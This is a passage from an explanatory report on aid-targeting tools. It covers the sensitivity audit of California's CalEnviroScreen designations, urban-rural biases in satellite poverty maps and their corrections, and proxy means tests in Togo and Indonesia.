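| Exposures (8 indicators) | ozone, traffic, pesticides | 64.57 |
| Environmental effects (6) | cleanup sites, solid waste | 40.96 |
| Sensitive populations (4) | asthma, low birth weight | 88.54 |
| Socioeconomic factors (5) | poverty, education, housing costs | 81.27 |

The first two groups form a pollution score, in which environmental effects have half weight. The other two form a population score:

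pollution = (64.57 + 0.5 × 40.96) / 1.5 = 56.70

population = (88.54 + 81.27) / 2 = 84.91

OEHHA divides each result by the highest value in the state and multiplies by 10, which gives Parlier 6.88 and 8.78. Multiplying the two gives the tract a final score of 60.41, which puts it in the top 5%.

The California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA), OEHHA's parent agency, decides which tracts are disadvantaged. The law specifies the kinds of criteria to use, but does not define "disadvantaged" or set how many places should qualify. CalEPA's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities* (2026) defends the 25% cut-off with statistics on hardship, such as the 15.3% of adults without a high school diploma and the 34.8% of Californians who are poor or nearly poor. Those figures would also support a much lower or higher cut-off. CalEPA also argues that a broad definition would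 spread the money too thinly.

### What a designation is worth

The money comes from large polluters, who buy emission permits at auction. Besides the 25% for disadvantaged communities, the law sets aside 5% for low-income communities and households anywhere, and another 5% for those within half a mile of a disadvantaged community. A poor tract that misses the cut-off can therefore still get some funding. CalMatters (2026) reports that disadvantaged communities have received at least $7.2 billion since 2015, and that some local grant programmes use the scores too.

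Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, estimated how much of a tract's funding is due to the label. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, in this case the 75th percentile. Comparing all designated tracts with the rest would be misleading, because designated tracts are poorer and more polluted and might attract more money anyway. But tracts at the 74th and 76th percentiles may hardly differ except that only the higher one has the label. If funding jumps at the 75th percentile, the label is the likely cause.

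The researchers added up each tract's climate funding from 2017 to 2021 and compared it with the tract's score in version 3.0, which was in force for most of that time. They fitted a line on each side of the cut-off, using tracts within about four percentile points of it and adjusting for race, poverty, pollution and population scores. Designation roughly doubled a tract's funding, raising it by an estimated 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%). For 2,007 designated tracts, that amounts to $2.08 billion over four years ($1.56 billion to $2.41 billion), or about $1 million each.

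The percentage is more certain than the dollar total. Other versions of the same analysis gave increases of 93% to 117%. The method measures the effect near the cut-off, so the total relies on the assumption that the label has the same proportional effect on tracts far above it. As a check, the researchers matched designated tracts with similar undesignated ones across a wider range of scores, and found increases of 83% to 93%. Some projects were recorded only by state assembly district, so the researchers also had to assume how those projects divided their money between tracts.

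### Eight versions of one tool

To find out how much the designations depend on the formula, Huynh and colleagues first rebuilt version 4.0 from its documentation. Their copy matched every official designation, and its scores agreed with the official ones to eight decimal places. They then varied three choices:

- **Scaling:** percentiles, or z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a tract is from the average.
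- **Aggregation:** multiplying the pollution and population scores, or averaging them.
- **Health indicators:** the existing three, or a wider set with survey data on asthma, heart disease, chronic lung disease, kidney disease and cancer.

Two options for each choice make eight versions. The table shows how many tracts have a different status from the one the official formula gives them:

| Scaling | Aggregation | Existing health indicators | Wider set |
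|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles | Multiply | official formula | 4.3% |
| Percentiles | Average | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| Z-scores | Multiply | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| Z-scores | Average | 8.4% | 9.8% |

About 1,300 tracts (16.1%) qualify under some of the eight versions but not others. The largest change from any single version is 9.8% of tracts, and the versions that keep percentiles each change at most 4.8%, so the result depends heavily on whether z-scores are a reasonable alternative.

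The case for z-scores is that percentiles hide extreme values. For a typical indicator, the gap between the 60th and 80th percentiles is 0.6 standard deviations, while the gap between the 80th and 99th is 2.6. The two gaps are almost equal in percentile points, so a tract with exceptionally dirty air scores only slightly higher than one with fairly dirty air. August and colleagues reply that using percentiles does not require confidence in the exact size of each measurement, and that the tool is meant to find places with many burdens rather than a few extreme ones.

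Multiplying the two scores also favours tracts with both high pollution and a vulnerable population. A tract with a pollution score of 9.2 and a population score of 4.3 has a product of 39.56 and just misses the cut-off. A tract with scores of 6.5 and 6.1 has a product of 39.65 and qualifies, although the average of its two scores is lower. OEHHA multiplies the scores on the grounds that poverty and ill health make pollution more harmful. In one study of older women that August and colleagues cite, the link between fine-particle pollution and heart disease was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. This finding supports some kind of interaction but does not show that a simple product is the right way to represent it.

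### Who gains and who loses

Each version of the formula selects about a quarter of all tracts, so a tract can enter only if another leaves. The version that differs most from the official one would add about 400 tracts and remove about as many. Huynh and colleagues estimate that the 400 added tracts would have received $632 million more over four years if designated.

That version would designate more tracts where many people of colour live in poverty, but fewer tracts with large populations of people of colour overall. Tracts with many Black residents would be less likely to be designated if OEHHA added illnesses such as cancer or kidney disease. Low birth weight is especially common among Black infants, and each added health indicator reduces the influence of birth weight on the score. Cancer also disproportionately affects Black people, but the disparity is smaller, so adding it would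 not offset that reduction.

OEHHA has since made a change of this kind by adding diabetes as a fourth health indicator in version 5.0, so low birth weight counts for a quarter of the health group instead of a third. Diabetes is also more common among Black adults than among white adults, so the change could raise or lower these tracts' scores overall.

CalEnviroScreen's indicators may miss need among immigrants. The tool measures respiratory health by emergency room visits for asthma, but some immigrant groups use emergency rooms less or have other lung problems. Like health care costs, this measure can make people who get less treatment look healthier. When Huynh and colleagues used survey data on chronic lung disease instead, more tracts where at least 30% of residents were born abroad qualified as disadvantaged.

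Some indicators also influence designation far more than their formal weights suggest, because they are correlated with each other. Education alone predicts a tract's designation with an AUC of 0.91. Pesticide use, with an AUC of 0.52, predicts it barely better than chance, which may matter in farming areas. An analysis by the California Legislature (2026) quotes the legislator who wrote the bill AB 1600 as arguing that the scoring thresholds keep farmworker communities out of climate programmes meant to help them.

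Huynh and colleagues also tested how much an insider could manipulate the tool for political ends. By adjusting the scaling, aggregation and weight of every indicator, they could raise the number of designated tracts in the less represented party's districts by 39% or cut it by 34%. This is an extreme case, since one indicator could count nine times as much as another, and people outside the agency would probably notice.

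### Why there is no false positive rate

If "disadvantaged" is the positive class, the false positive rate is the share of truly non-disadvantaged tracts that get the label, and a missed community is a false negative. As with the English index, calculating either rate requires a separate measure of need, which California lacks. The state counts a tract as disadvantaged mainly because CalEnviroScreen ranks it in the top quarter.

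We can calculate the official tool's error rates if we treat one of the other versions as the truth. The official tool and the version that differs most from it each designate about 2,000 of 8,035 tracts, including about 400 that the other does not. If we treat that version as the truth, the official tool misses about 20% of disadvantaged tracts and has a false positive rate of about 7%. If we treat the official tool as the truth instead, the other version has the same two error rates, so the rates measure how much the versions disagree and can't show which is more accurate.

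Comparing many versions of the formula can still show which designations could easily change. Huynh and colleagues estimate that a tract at the 75th percentile could move within a range of 44 percentile ranks across versions, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th. The most burdened tracts are therefore likely to qualify under almost any reasonable formula, while a designation near the cut-off may depend mostly on which formula is chosen.

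The eight versions share most of their data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. None includes indoor air quality, for which San Francisco has data but the state as a whole does not. If bad indoor air is a neighbourhood's main problem, all eight could miss the neighbourhood.

A narrower purpose would make it easier to define which tracts the tool should identify. If officials wanted to find homes with unsafe water, they could test tap water in a random sample of tracts and count how many unsafe ones the tool had missed. But the climate money pays for things as different as public transport, affordable housing and farm subsidies, and no such test exists for "disadvantaged" in general.

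### Designating tracts under more than one version

Huynh and colleagues recommend designating any tract that qualifies under at least one of several models. California did something similar in 2022, when it kept the tracts that had qualified under version 3.0 alongside those that qualified under 4.0. Huynh and colleagues calculate that this made designations 40.7% less sensitive to the choice of model. Including their own alternative model as well would have raised the reduction to 71.0% and added about 10% more tracts.

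Combining models means that communities no longer compete for a fixed number of places, but they still compete for money. CalEPA combined models again in 2026, and so designated 436 tracts that no longer qualified on their current scores. OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities* lists them with 2,259 tracts from the top quarter of version 5.0 and 9 heavily polluted tracts without an overall score. Tribal lands also qualify, because the state lacks much of the data it would need to score them. If total funding stayed the same, adding the 436 tracts would reduce the average per tract by about 16%.

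The state's approach also does less than the audit recommended. Versions 4.0 and 5.0 use the same formula with different data, so combining them helps communities that qualified before keep their status when the data change, but doesn't help those that a questionable choice of formula has always missed.

August and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's results are sensitive to which indicators it uses and how it combines data, and that critics fear it could exclude vulnerable communities. They answer that public input, transparency and reproducibility guard against misuse. Those safeguards made the audit possible, but a tract's designation still depends just as much on the formula.

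Huynh and colleagues also suggest tiered funding, or a lottery weighted by score and uncertainty. Tiers seem the better answer to the cut-off problem, where funding for two nearly identical tracts can now differ by about $1 million over four years because one ranks slightly higher. If funding rose gradually with the score, a small change in rank would have only a small effect. England's "extent" measure similarly gives partial weight to areas just outside the most deprived tenth.

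### Gains and losses in 2026

Version 5.0 added indicators for diabetes and for small sources of toxic air pollution, such as gas stations and oil wells. OEHHA also updated the existing data and adopted the 2020 census boundaries, which raised the number of tracts from 8,035 to 9,106. About 80% of the top quarter stayed the same, according to CalEPA, so the update replaced roughly as much of it as the most different formula in the audit would have.

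LAist reports that the Bay Area and the Central Valley fell slightly in the draft ranking. Most tracts that fell out of the top quarter keep their designation because they qualified under version 4.0. That rule does not cover the 307 tracts that kept their designation in 2022 only because they had qualified under version 3.0, so those tracts lost it in 2026 unless they qualified in some other way.

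The loudest complaints came from San Francisco, where six tracts in Chinatown and the Tenderloin were in the top quarter of the January draft but not of the final version. In a letter to CalEPA, the City of San Francisco (2026) objected that only four of its 13 environmental justice communities counted as disadvantaged. State officials told CalMatters that the scores rank tracts against one another and do not measure need in absolute terms. A neighbourhood can therefore drop out of the top quarter because other tracts' scores rose, even if it is no cleaner or richer than before.

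Some of the complaints exposed errors. OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) reports that the draft had left out part of the diesel emissions in Hunters Point, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a contaminated former naval shipyard. The draft had also left out a large producer of hazardous waste there, whose address was wrong in the records. OEHHA corrected both omissions.

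Another reason for the neighbourhood's lower score is harder to fix. The tract's population had doubled since version 4.0, probably because better-off people had moved into new housing. If 1,000 of a tract's 2,000 residents are poor and 2,000 richer people move in, the poverty rate falls from 50% to 25%, but the tract still has 1,000 poor residents. OEHHA accepts that long-term residents may be no better off, and its map now marks tracts that have changed sharply as places where users should look at local evidence.

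Brightline Defense, a San Francisco advocacy group, asked CalEPA to extend the designation to the top 35% of tracts, to all tracts within half a mile of the top quarter, and to tracts that had qualified under version 3.0. The final designation in September 2026 adopted none of these. OEHHA said changes to the model's weights or structure were not feasible for version 5.0. It plans to start work on the next version in 2027.

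## Poverty maps made from satellite images

Many poorer countries have no recent poverty figures for most of their towns and villages, so some governments estimate local poverty from satellite images. The maps distinguish rich cities from poor countryside fairly well, but they are worse at telling poor areas from better-off ones within cities or within the countryside. Using them can also shift aid between cities and the countryside.

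Researchers in this field usually treat "poor" as the positive class, so a poor area that a map misses is a false negative.

### From a survey to a map

The maps still depend on household surveys. Tan, Wang and colleagues report in *Poverty Mapping* (2026) that the Demographic and Health Surveys, one of the main sources, have covered more than 90 countries since 1984. A year's survey in one country costs $1.5 million to $2 million. Interviewers visit a sample of villages and city neighbourhoods and ask households what they own, such as a television or a flush toilet. Researchers turn the answers into a wealth score for each place.

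A model then extends the scores to places that the interviewers did not visit:

1. Researchers take satellite images of each surveyed place and convert them into numbers, called features, that describe the colours and textures in the image.
2. The model learns which combination of features best predicts the wealth score.
3. Researchers apply the model to images of all the other places.
4. Officials rank the places by predicted wealth and select the poorest, or select every place below a fixed line.

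The Asian Development Bank used poverty maps made from satellite images in a food aid programme in the Philippines. According to ADB (2021), the bank had trouble getting data from the government's household register, and the official poverty maps were not detailed enough. Togo used satellite estimates to choose its 100 poorest cantons for emergency cash, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*.

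Nigeria used satellite data to look for poor people in cities. Only about 20% of the people on its existing social register lived in urban areas, according to the World Bank. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government set up a cash programme for poor people in urban and semi-urban areas who had no other support. Privacy International's *Nigerian cash-transfer programme uses machine learning, big data analysis* quotes the vice-president as saying that the programme relied on satellite remote sensing and machine learning. A minister later told the newspaper Leadership that officials had also used satellite images to locate urban slums for the social register.

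### How many of the poorest regions the maps find

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested this kind of map in Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. They used about 4,000 image features from a public system that applies random filters to each image and records how strongly each filter responds. For each country they fitted a ridge regression, which chooses the weights **β** that minimise

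Σ (*w*ᵢ − **x**ᵢ · **β**)² + λ‖**β**‖²

Here *w*ᵢ is the surveyed wealth of region *i* and **x**ᵢ its image features. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second penalises large weights so that the model does not fit noise in the sample.

The researchers trained the model on a random 75% of a country's regions and tested it on the other 25%, repeating this for 100 random splits. They then simulated aid programmes that select the 20% of test regions with the lowest predicted wealth, and checked how many of these were among the poorest 20% according to the survey. Because the selected group and the poorest group are the same size, recall equals precision.

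| Simulated programme | Recall across the ten countries | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 20% of all regions | 54–71% | 29–46% |
| Poorest 20% of rural regions | 38–73% | 27–62% |
| Poorest 20% of urban regions | 46–65% | 35–54% |

Choosing regions at random would give a recall of 20%, so the maps contain a lot of information. But much of it is about the difference between city and countryside, which doesn't help a programme that operates in only one of them. In Nigeria and six other countries, the model ranked rural regions more accurately than urban ones. A programme for Nigeria's urban poor, like the one during the pandemic, would therefore use this kind of map where it is less accurate.

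The rural and urban rows describe separate programmes, not the two parts of the national one, so they do not show whether the national programme misses a larger share of poor rural regions or poor urban regions. A test of equalised odds would need that comparison.

Recall may also be lower in practice than in tests, because a random split often puts a test region next to one in the training data. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Sri Lanka, using satellite and mobile phone data from 2013 and census data from 2012. The model found 87% of the poorest quarter of areas with a random split, but 83% when whole districts were kept out of the training data. When one whole province at a time was kept out, recall ranged from 94% in the Western Province to 46% in the Northern Province. Aiken and colleagues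 chose random splits because governments usually apply a map in the same country that supplied the survey. That is reasonable if the survey covers every part of the country, but less so if conflict or distance kept interviewers out of some regions.

A map with many errors can still direct aid better than the existing system. In a simulation by Jung, Kim and colleagues (*Multimodal poverty mapping and geographic transfer allocation*, 2026), moving aid to the most deprived areas reduced the severity of poverty 30% more than current practice did. But they warn that focusing only on the poorest mapped areas can distribute aid very unevenly when the estimates are uncertain.

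### How the maps shift aid between city and countryside

Aiken and colleagues also compared the rural share of the regions selected by the national programme with the share that the survey would have given:

| Country | Rural share, survey | Rural share, satellite map | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 |
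| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| India | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |

Rural areas received about 1 to 5 percentage points too little in eight countries, and 2 to 3 points too much in the other two.

These seemingly small differences can matter a great deal to the smaller group. In the Philippines, the urban share of the selected regions fell from 9.7% to 6.4%. Even if every urban region on the list was rightly selected, the programme would have missed about a third of the poorest urban regions.

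The differences also hide most of the errors. In Peru, at least 29% of the places went to regions outside the poorest fifth. Urban regions received only 7.6% of all places, so at least 21% went to the wrong rural regions. An audit of the rural share alone would miss all of these rural errors.

### The pull toward the mean

Poor rural areas lose out partly because models make too few extreme predictions. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) explain why in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. Suppose an image shows a place with a wealth score of 80, but the training data contain only one such place and thousands with scores around 70. The model makes smaller errors on average if it predicts a score closer to 70. In their African data, a true difference of 10 points between places became a predicted difference of 7.9 points on average.

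The pull makes poor places look richer and rich places look poorer. Whether it changes who receives aid depends on how the programme selects places. Suppose average wealth is 50, and compare a model that keeps 80% of every place's distance from the average with one that keeps only 40% for villages:

| | True wealth | Predicted, equal pull | Predicted, stronger pull for villages |
|---|---|---|---|
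| Poor village | 20 | 26 | 38 |
| Poor city district | 30 | 34 | 34 |

If the pull is equal, the village still ranks as the poorer of the two, so a programme that could help only one area would choose correctly. If the pull is stronger for villages, that programme would choose the city district instead. A programme that helped every area below a fixed line of 25 would miss the village in both cases.

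The pull could well be stronger in the countryside, because images of rural regions resemble one another more than images of urban regions do. (Part of that resemblance may come from averaging more images for each rural region.)

Random errors also tend to take aid away from rural areas when most of the poorest regions are rural. In Peru, 97% of the poorest regions are rural, but 61% of all regions are urban, so mistakes often replace a rural region with an urban one. To see how much random error could explain, Aiken and colleagues added noise to the surveyed wealth scores until the scores were as inaccurate as the satellite predictions. The noisy scores usually made rural regions look too rich, often by more than the satellite predictions did.

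### When buildings stand in for wealth

In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received too little aid under the noisy scores but too much under the satellite maps, a difference that random error cannot explain. Aiken and colleagues suggest that the models rely on visible signs of urban development, and so miss poor people who live in built-up areas.

Suppose a model has learned only that built-up places tend to be richer, and predicts wealth as 20 plus half the percentage of land that is built up:

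| | Built-up land | True wealth | Predicted wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded informal settlement | 80% | 20 | 60 |
| Village | 10% | 30 | 25 |

The settlement is poorer than the village, but the model rates it as much richer. A programme with one place would choose the village.

Real models use more information than this, but in some countries they use surprisingly little more. In Honduras, wealth predictions from satellite images had a rank correlation of 0.82 with true wealth, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Satellite-based predictions of whether a region was urban did almost as well, at 0.75.

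The evidence for which mechanism applies to which countries is weaker. Aiken and colleagues associate the loss of rural aid with a strong correlation between wealth and urban location. But India and Mexico gave rural areas too little even though the correlation in India (0.30) is almost as weak as in the United States (0.28), and the correlation in Mexico (0.51) is slightly weaker than in the Philippines (0.53).

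They also checked whether aid shifted more in runs where each mechanism was stronger. For the reliance on urban appearance, the correlation was 0.47 in the United States and 0.19 in the Philippines. For the pull toward the mean, the correlations in the eight other countries ran from −0.03 to −0.31, where a negative value means a stronger pull went with less rural aid. With 100 runs, correlations weaker than about 0.2 could easily be chance. The check therefore supports the urban-appearance explanation in the United States and the pull toward the mean in Kenya, but is inconclusive for the other countries.

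### Adjusting predictions and cut-offs by group

Aiken and colleagues tested two corrections. The simpler one shifts all the predictions in each group so that their average matches the survey average. If rural regions have an average wealth of 30 in the survey but an average prediction of 35, it subtracts 5 from every rural prediction. If urban regions average 60 in the survey but 54 in the predictions, it adds 6 to every urban prediction.

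This often brought the distribution of aid closer to the survey's, and it slightly improved overall accuracy in some countries. But it always moved aid towards rural areas, because it widened the predicted wealth gap between city and countryside. It could therefore worsen the distribution in the Philippines and the United States, where rural areas already received too much aid. In Mexico, rural areas went from receiving too little aid to receiving too much. In the example above, it would raise the predicted wealth of the informal settlement from 60 to 66, making the settlement even less likely to get help.

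The other correction sets a separate cut-off for each group. If 90% of the poorest regions in the survey are rural, a programme with 100 places reserves 90 for the rural regions with the lowest predictions and 10 for the urban ones. This brought the rural share close to the correct value in all ten countries, which is unsurprising because the training and test regions were random samples of the same survey. A government working from an old survey might reserve the wrong number of places.

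Neither correction changes the order of regions within a group, so a poor village that the model ranks behind a richer one in the same group stays behind it. The corrections can therefore fix the division of aid between city and countryside without helping officials find the poorest villages.

Both corrections also require a reliable urban or rural label for every area on the map, including those the survey never visited. When the researchers guessed the labels from satellite images, neither correction helped much, probably because the guesses repeat the mistakes in the wealth predictions. For example, a poor rural town with many buildings might have a true wealth of 30 and a predicted wealth of 45. With the correct label, the adjustment lowers the prediction to 40. If the buildings lead the model to label the town as urban, the adjustment raises the prediction to 51. With separate cut-offs,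 the mislabelled town would compete for one of the 10 urban places.

Even official urban and rural labels depend on how a country defines them. Mexico counts a municipality as rural if most of its people live in communities of fewer than 2,500. The American data use much larger areas, and a rural one can contain a town of almost 20,000 people. A correction based on these labels treats every place with the same label alike, whether it is a remote village or a small town.

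### Castes and tribes in Indian villages

A map can also treat villages differently depending on who lives there. In *Under the Radar*, Kondmann and Zhu (2021) looked for such differences in predictions for India's scheduled castes and scheduled tribes, groups that have long faced discrimination and qualify for special support. The scheduled castes include people whom higher castes once treated as "untouchable", and the scheduled tribes are indigenous communities.

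The researchers had data on 525,255 villages. They predicted each village's share of households in poverty from its location and the brightness of its lights at night. They used a linear regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained the models in some states and tested them in others.

One test for bias matched each village that had an above-median share of scheduled caste or tribe members with the most similar village below the median, based on latitude, longitude, poverty, electrification and population. If the matched villages are equally poor and otherwise alike, a fair model should make the same average error for both groups.

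| Villages with more members of | Difference in predicted poverty, linear regression | Difference in predicted poverty, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tribes | +1.09 points | +1.21 points |
| Scheduled castes | −0.30 points | −0.40 points |

The models overestimated poverty in villages with scheduled tribes by 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points compared with matched villages, which could bring them extra aid. They underestimated poverty where scheduled castes were more numerous, so those villages could lose aid.

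Kondmann and Zhu suggest that governments may invest less in electricity and infrastructure for tribal villages, which could make these villages look darker than equally poor ones elsewhere. Scheduled castes are more evenly spread across the country, and light from richer neighbours may make their villages look brighter. Kondmann and Zhu do not test either explanation.

The comparison for scheduled tribes is also broad. More than half of all villages have no scheduled tribe members, so the median share is zero and a village with very few members counts as above the median. The difference may be larger in villages where most people belong to a scheduled tribe.

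### Why an average error is not a miss rate

We cannot calculate from these differences how many poor villages a programme would miss, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average error. A miss rate counts only the poor villages that the cut-off wrongly excludes.

Suppose a programme helps villages where predicted poverty is at least 40%. Two groups each have four villages with a true poverty rate of 45%:

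| | Predicted poverty rates | Average error | Villages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 44%, 44%, 44%, 44% | −1 point | 0 of 4 |
| Group B | 35%, 35%, 55%, 59% | +1 point | 2 of 4 |

The model overestimates poverty in group B on average but misses half of its villages. It underestimates poverty in group A and misses none.

In the Indian data, the errors for individual villages are much larger than the average differences between groups. The random forest explained only 32% of the variation in village poverty rates, which have a standard deviation of 22 points. That implies a typical error of roughly 18 points, while the average differences are 0.3 to 1.2 points. The miss rates could therefore depend more on how widely the errors vary within each group than on their average. To find out, Kondmann and Zhu would need to choose a cut-off and count the missed villages in each group.

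### Newer image models

Models have improved since these audits, but the recent studies that measure the urban–rural difference in accuracy still find one. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues found a rank correlation between predicted and actual wealth of 0.76 in rural areas and 0.52 in urban ones.

Their data also show how the definition of poverty can hide an urban problem entirely. They trained the model to identify areas below a cut-off on an index of household assets, and all 1,925 areas below it were rural. Because the training labels included no poor urban areas, the urban miss rate is undefined and cannot be compared with the rural rate. Cities may still contain many poor people whom an area average or an asset index does not identify.

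Poor areas surrounded by richer ones may also be hard to find. Prediction errors were 10.8% larger in the third of areas that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. The first group also includes rich areas with poor neighbours, so the figure does not measure how often poor enclaves are missed. Adding features that compared each area with its surroundings made almost no difference.

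Phone records can add useful information, as Aiken and colleagues had suggested. In Sri Lanka, the model identified 69% of the 25 poorest districts with satellite and other map data, 67% with phone data, and 86% with both. The combined model also used extra image features, so phone data may not explain the whole improvement. But phone data are also less accurate within urban or rural areas than across a whole country. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026) reports correlations with household wealth in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire of 0.44 to 0.60 nationally, 0.33 to 0.51 in urban areas and 0.32 to 0.37 in rural areas.

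Some of the newest systems are foundation models, which learn general patterns from many images before researchers adapt them to a particular task. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempov, a model trained on three million pairs of satellite images. Tempov needs far less survey data than earlier models and can track changes in wealth over time. It explained an average of 66% of the variation in wealth across Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh. Aiken and colleagues' much simpler model explained 58% in Kenya and 65% in Nigeria, although the surveys were different. All these figures combine urban and rural areas, so they do not measure whether Tempov is better at finding poor districts within a city.

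Other new methods have brought modest or uneven gains. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (Pettersson and Daoud, 2025) slightly improved accuracy by combining image summaries from the AlphaEarth foundation model with information about nearby places. *Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation* (2026) studied how liveable places are and found that adding the output of a single foundation model sometimes made predictions worse in rural areas, probably because foundation models learn mostly from urban images. Combining three of them solved the problem.

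Researchers can also reduce the pull toward the mean after training. If a model's predictions equal 0.8 times true wealth plus 10, subtracting 10 and dividing by 0.8 removes the pull. The poor village with a prediction of 26 gets its true score of 20, and a programme with a fixed line of 25 would now include it. But this correction doesn't change how places rank, so a programme that selects the poorest 20% would still select the same places. It also enlarges any random errors in the predictions.

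Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud tested a more flexible correction that accounts for how common each predicted value is. In district averages, a true wealth difference of 10 points appeared as 8.3 points in the original predictions and 9.0 after the correction. For individual places, an alternative training method raised the figure from 7.9 to 9.9, but it reduced the share of the variation in wealth that the model explained from 74–76% to 67–70%. The researchers wanted better estimates of what aid projects achieve, and a correction that works for district averages may not help identify more of the poorest villages.

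### Putting a limit on missed neighbourhoods

An accurate map can still miss many poor places near the poverty line. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, built a model that explained 75% of the variation in wealth across African neighbourhoods, among the best results in the field. When they used the model to identify neighbourhoods with wealth scores below 20 out of 100, it missed 20.1% of them and wrongly flagged 13.3% of those above that cutoff.

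One solution is to leave uncertain neighbourhoods undecided. Researchers set the rules for rejecting and including neighbourhoods using surveyed ones that the model had not trained on. They made the rules strict enough to wrongly reject at most 5% of the poor neighbourhoods and wrongly include at most 5% of the others. The rules classified 69% of neighbourhoods and left 31% undecided.

In an aid programme, officials would pay the neighbourhoods that the model confidently classifies as poor and send interviewers to those it cannot classify confidently. Pettersson and colleagues simulated this in 17 countries, using assumed survey costs. On average, each eligible neighbourhood that received aid got more money than it would have if officials had surveyed or paid every neighbourhood, under the same limit on excluding eligible neighbourhoods.

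The limit applies to all poor neighbourhoods together, so it does not guarantee a low miss rate in each group. Suppose a country has 900 poor rural neighbourhoods and 100 poor urban ones. If the programme misses 27 of the rural neighbourhoods and 23 of the urban ones, its overall miss rate is 5%, but the rate is 3% for rural neighbourhoods and 23% for urban ones.

Pettersson and colleagues suggest that calibrating separately for each group could probably fix this. This would require enough recent survey data from both cities and the countryside, which may become harder to get. The United States Agency for International Development funded the Demographic and Health Surveys, and Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud expect cuts to the agency to make new survey rounds unlikely.

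## Household poverty scores in Indonesia, Togo and Bangladesh

A government that has chosen a poor area often still has to find the poor households in it. The usual tool is the proxy means test, which estimates living standards from traits such as housing and assets. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

These formulas miss many poor households, partly because they overestimate how well off the poorest are. In 2026 such errors set off a public dispute in Indonesia. Researchers in Togo and Bangladesh have tested phone records as a cheaper substitute. Phone records identified more of the poor than the maps available in Togo, but far fewer than a proxy means test in Bangladesh. Both studies treat "poor" as the positive class, so a missed poor household is a false negative.

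### How a proxy means test works

The regression behind a proxy means test often predicts the logarithm of a household's consumption from easily observed traits. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) give household size and the gender of the household head as examples.

Suppose the regression starts from 6.0, subtracts 0.1 for each household member, and adds 0.3 for a cement roof and 0.4 for a refrigerator. A family of five with a cement roof and no refrigerator scores 6.0 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 5.8, so its estimated consumption is *e*^5.8, or about 330. Every family with the same traits gets this estimate, including one whose main earner lost their job last month.

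Like the satellite models, the formula pulls its estimates toward the average. In a linear regression, the strength of the pull depends on R², the share of the variation in log consumption that the traits explain:

average predicted distance from the mean = R² × true distance from the mean

Both distances are in logarithms. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) built a test for Togo from 12 traits, with an R² of 0.48. Tests in Indonesia, Peru and Jamaica have had values between 0.41 and 0.66. If a typical household consumes 600, an R² of 0.48 has this effect:

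| True consumption | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 430 |
| 600 | 600 |
| 1,200 | 837 |

With a poverty line of 400, the average household that consumes 300 would not qualify. Estimates move even closer to the overall average where household traits explain less of the variation in consumption. A separate formula for rural Togo had an R² of only 0.17, which would raise the estimate for a household consuming 300 to 533.

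The pull of scores toward the average also reduces the number of households that qualify. Suppose 20% of households are below a fixed poverty line, and both log consumption and the scores follow a bell curve. With an R² of 0.48, only about 11% of households would score below the line. Even if all of them were poor, the programme would miss 44% of the poor.

Evidence from nine African countries fits this pattern. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test?*, found that standard tests help to filter out people who are not poor but exclude many who are. Methods that concentrate on the poor generally did better. One of these is quantile regression, which can predict a low percentile of consumption among households with given traits instead of the average. If the target is the 20th percentile, the regression treats an overestimate as four times as bad as an underestimate of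 the same size. This lowers the scores, so more households qualify, both poor and non-poor.

When a programme has a fixed number of places, only the ranking of households determines who gets one, and that ranking contains errors. In a simulated national programme for the poorest 29% of households in Togo, Aiken and colleagues found that a proxy means test missed 37% of those households. They built and tested the formula on the same survey, and expect a real one to do worse as its data age.

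### Indonesia's disputed ranking

Statistics Indonesia (BPS), the national statistics office, uses the country's welfare registry, the Single National Socioeconomic Data (DTSEN), to sort families into deciles by their estimated spending. The ranking uses spending instead of income and draws on more than 30 variables, according to Metro TV's *BPS Ungkap Penyebab DTSEN Tidak Gunakan Pendapatan dan Perubahan Desil* (2026). BPS does not measure each household's spending directly, as Jumar (2026) notes in *Mempersoalkan Akurasi Data untuk Akses Subsidi*.

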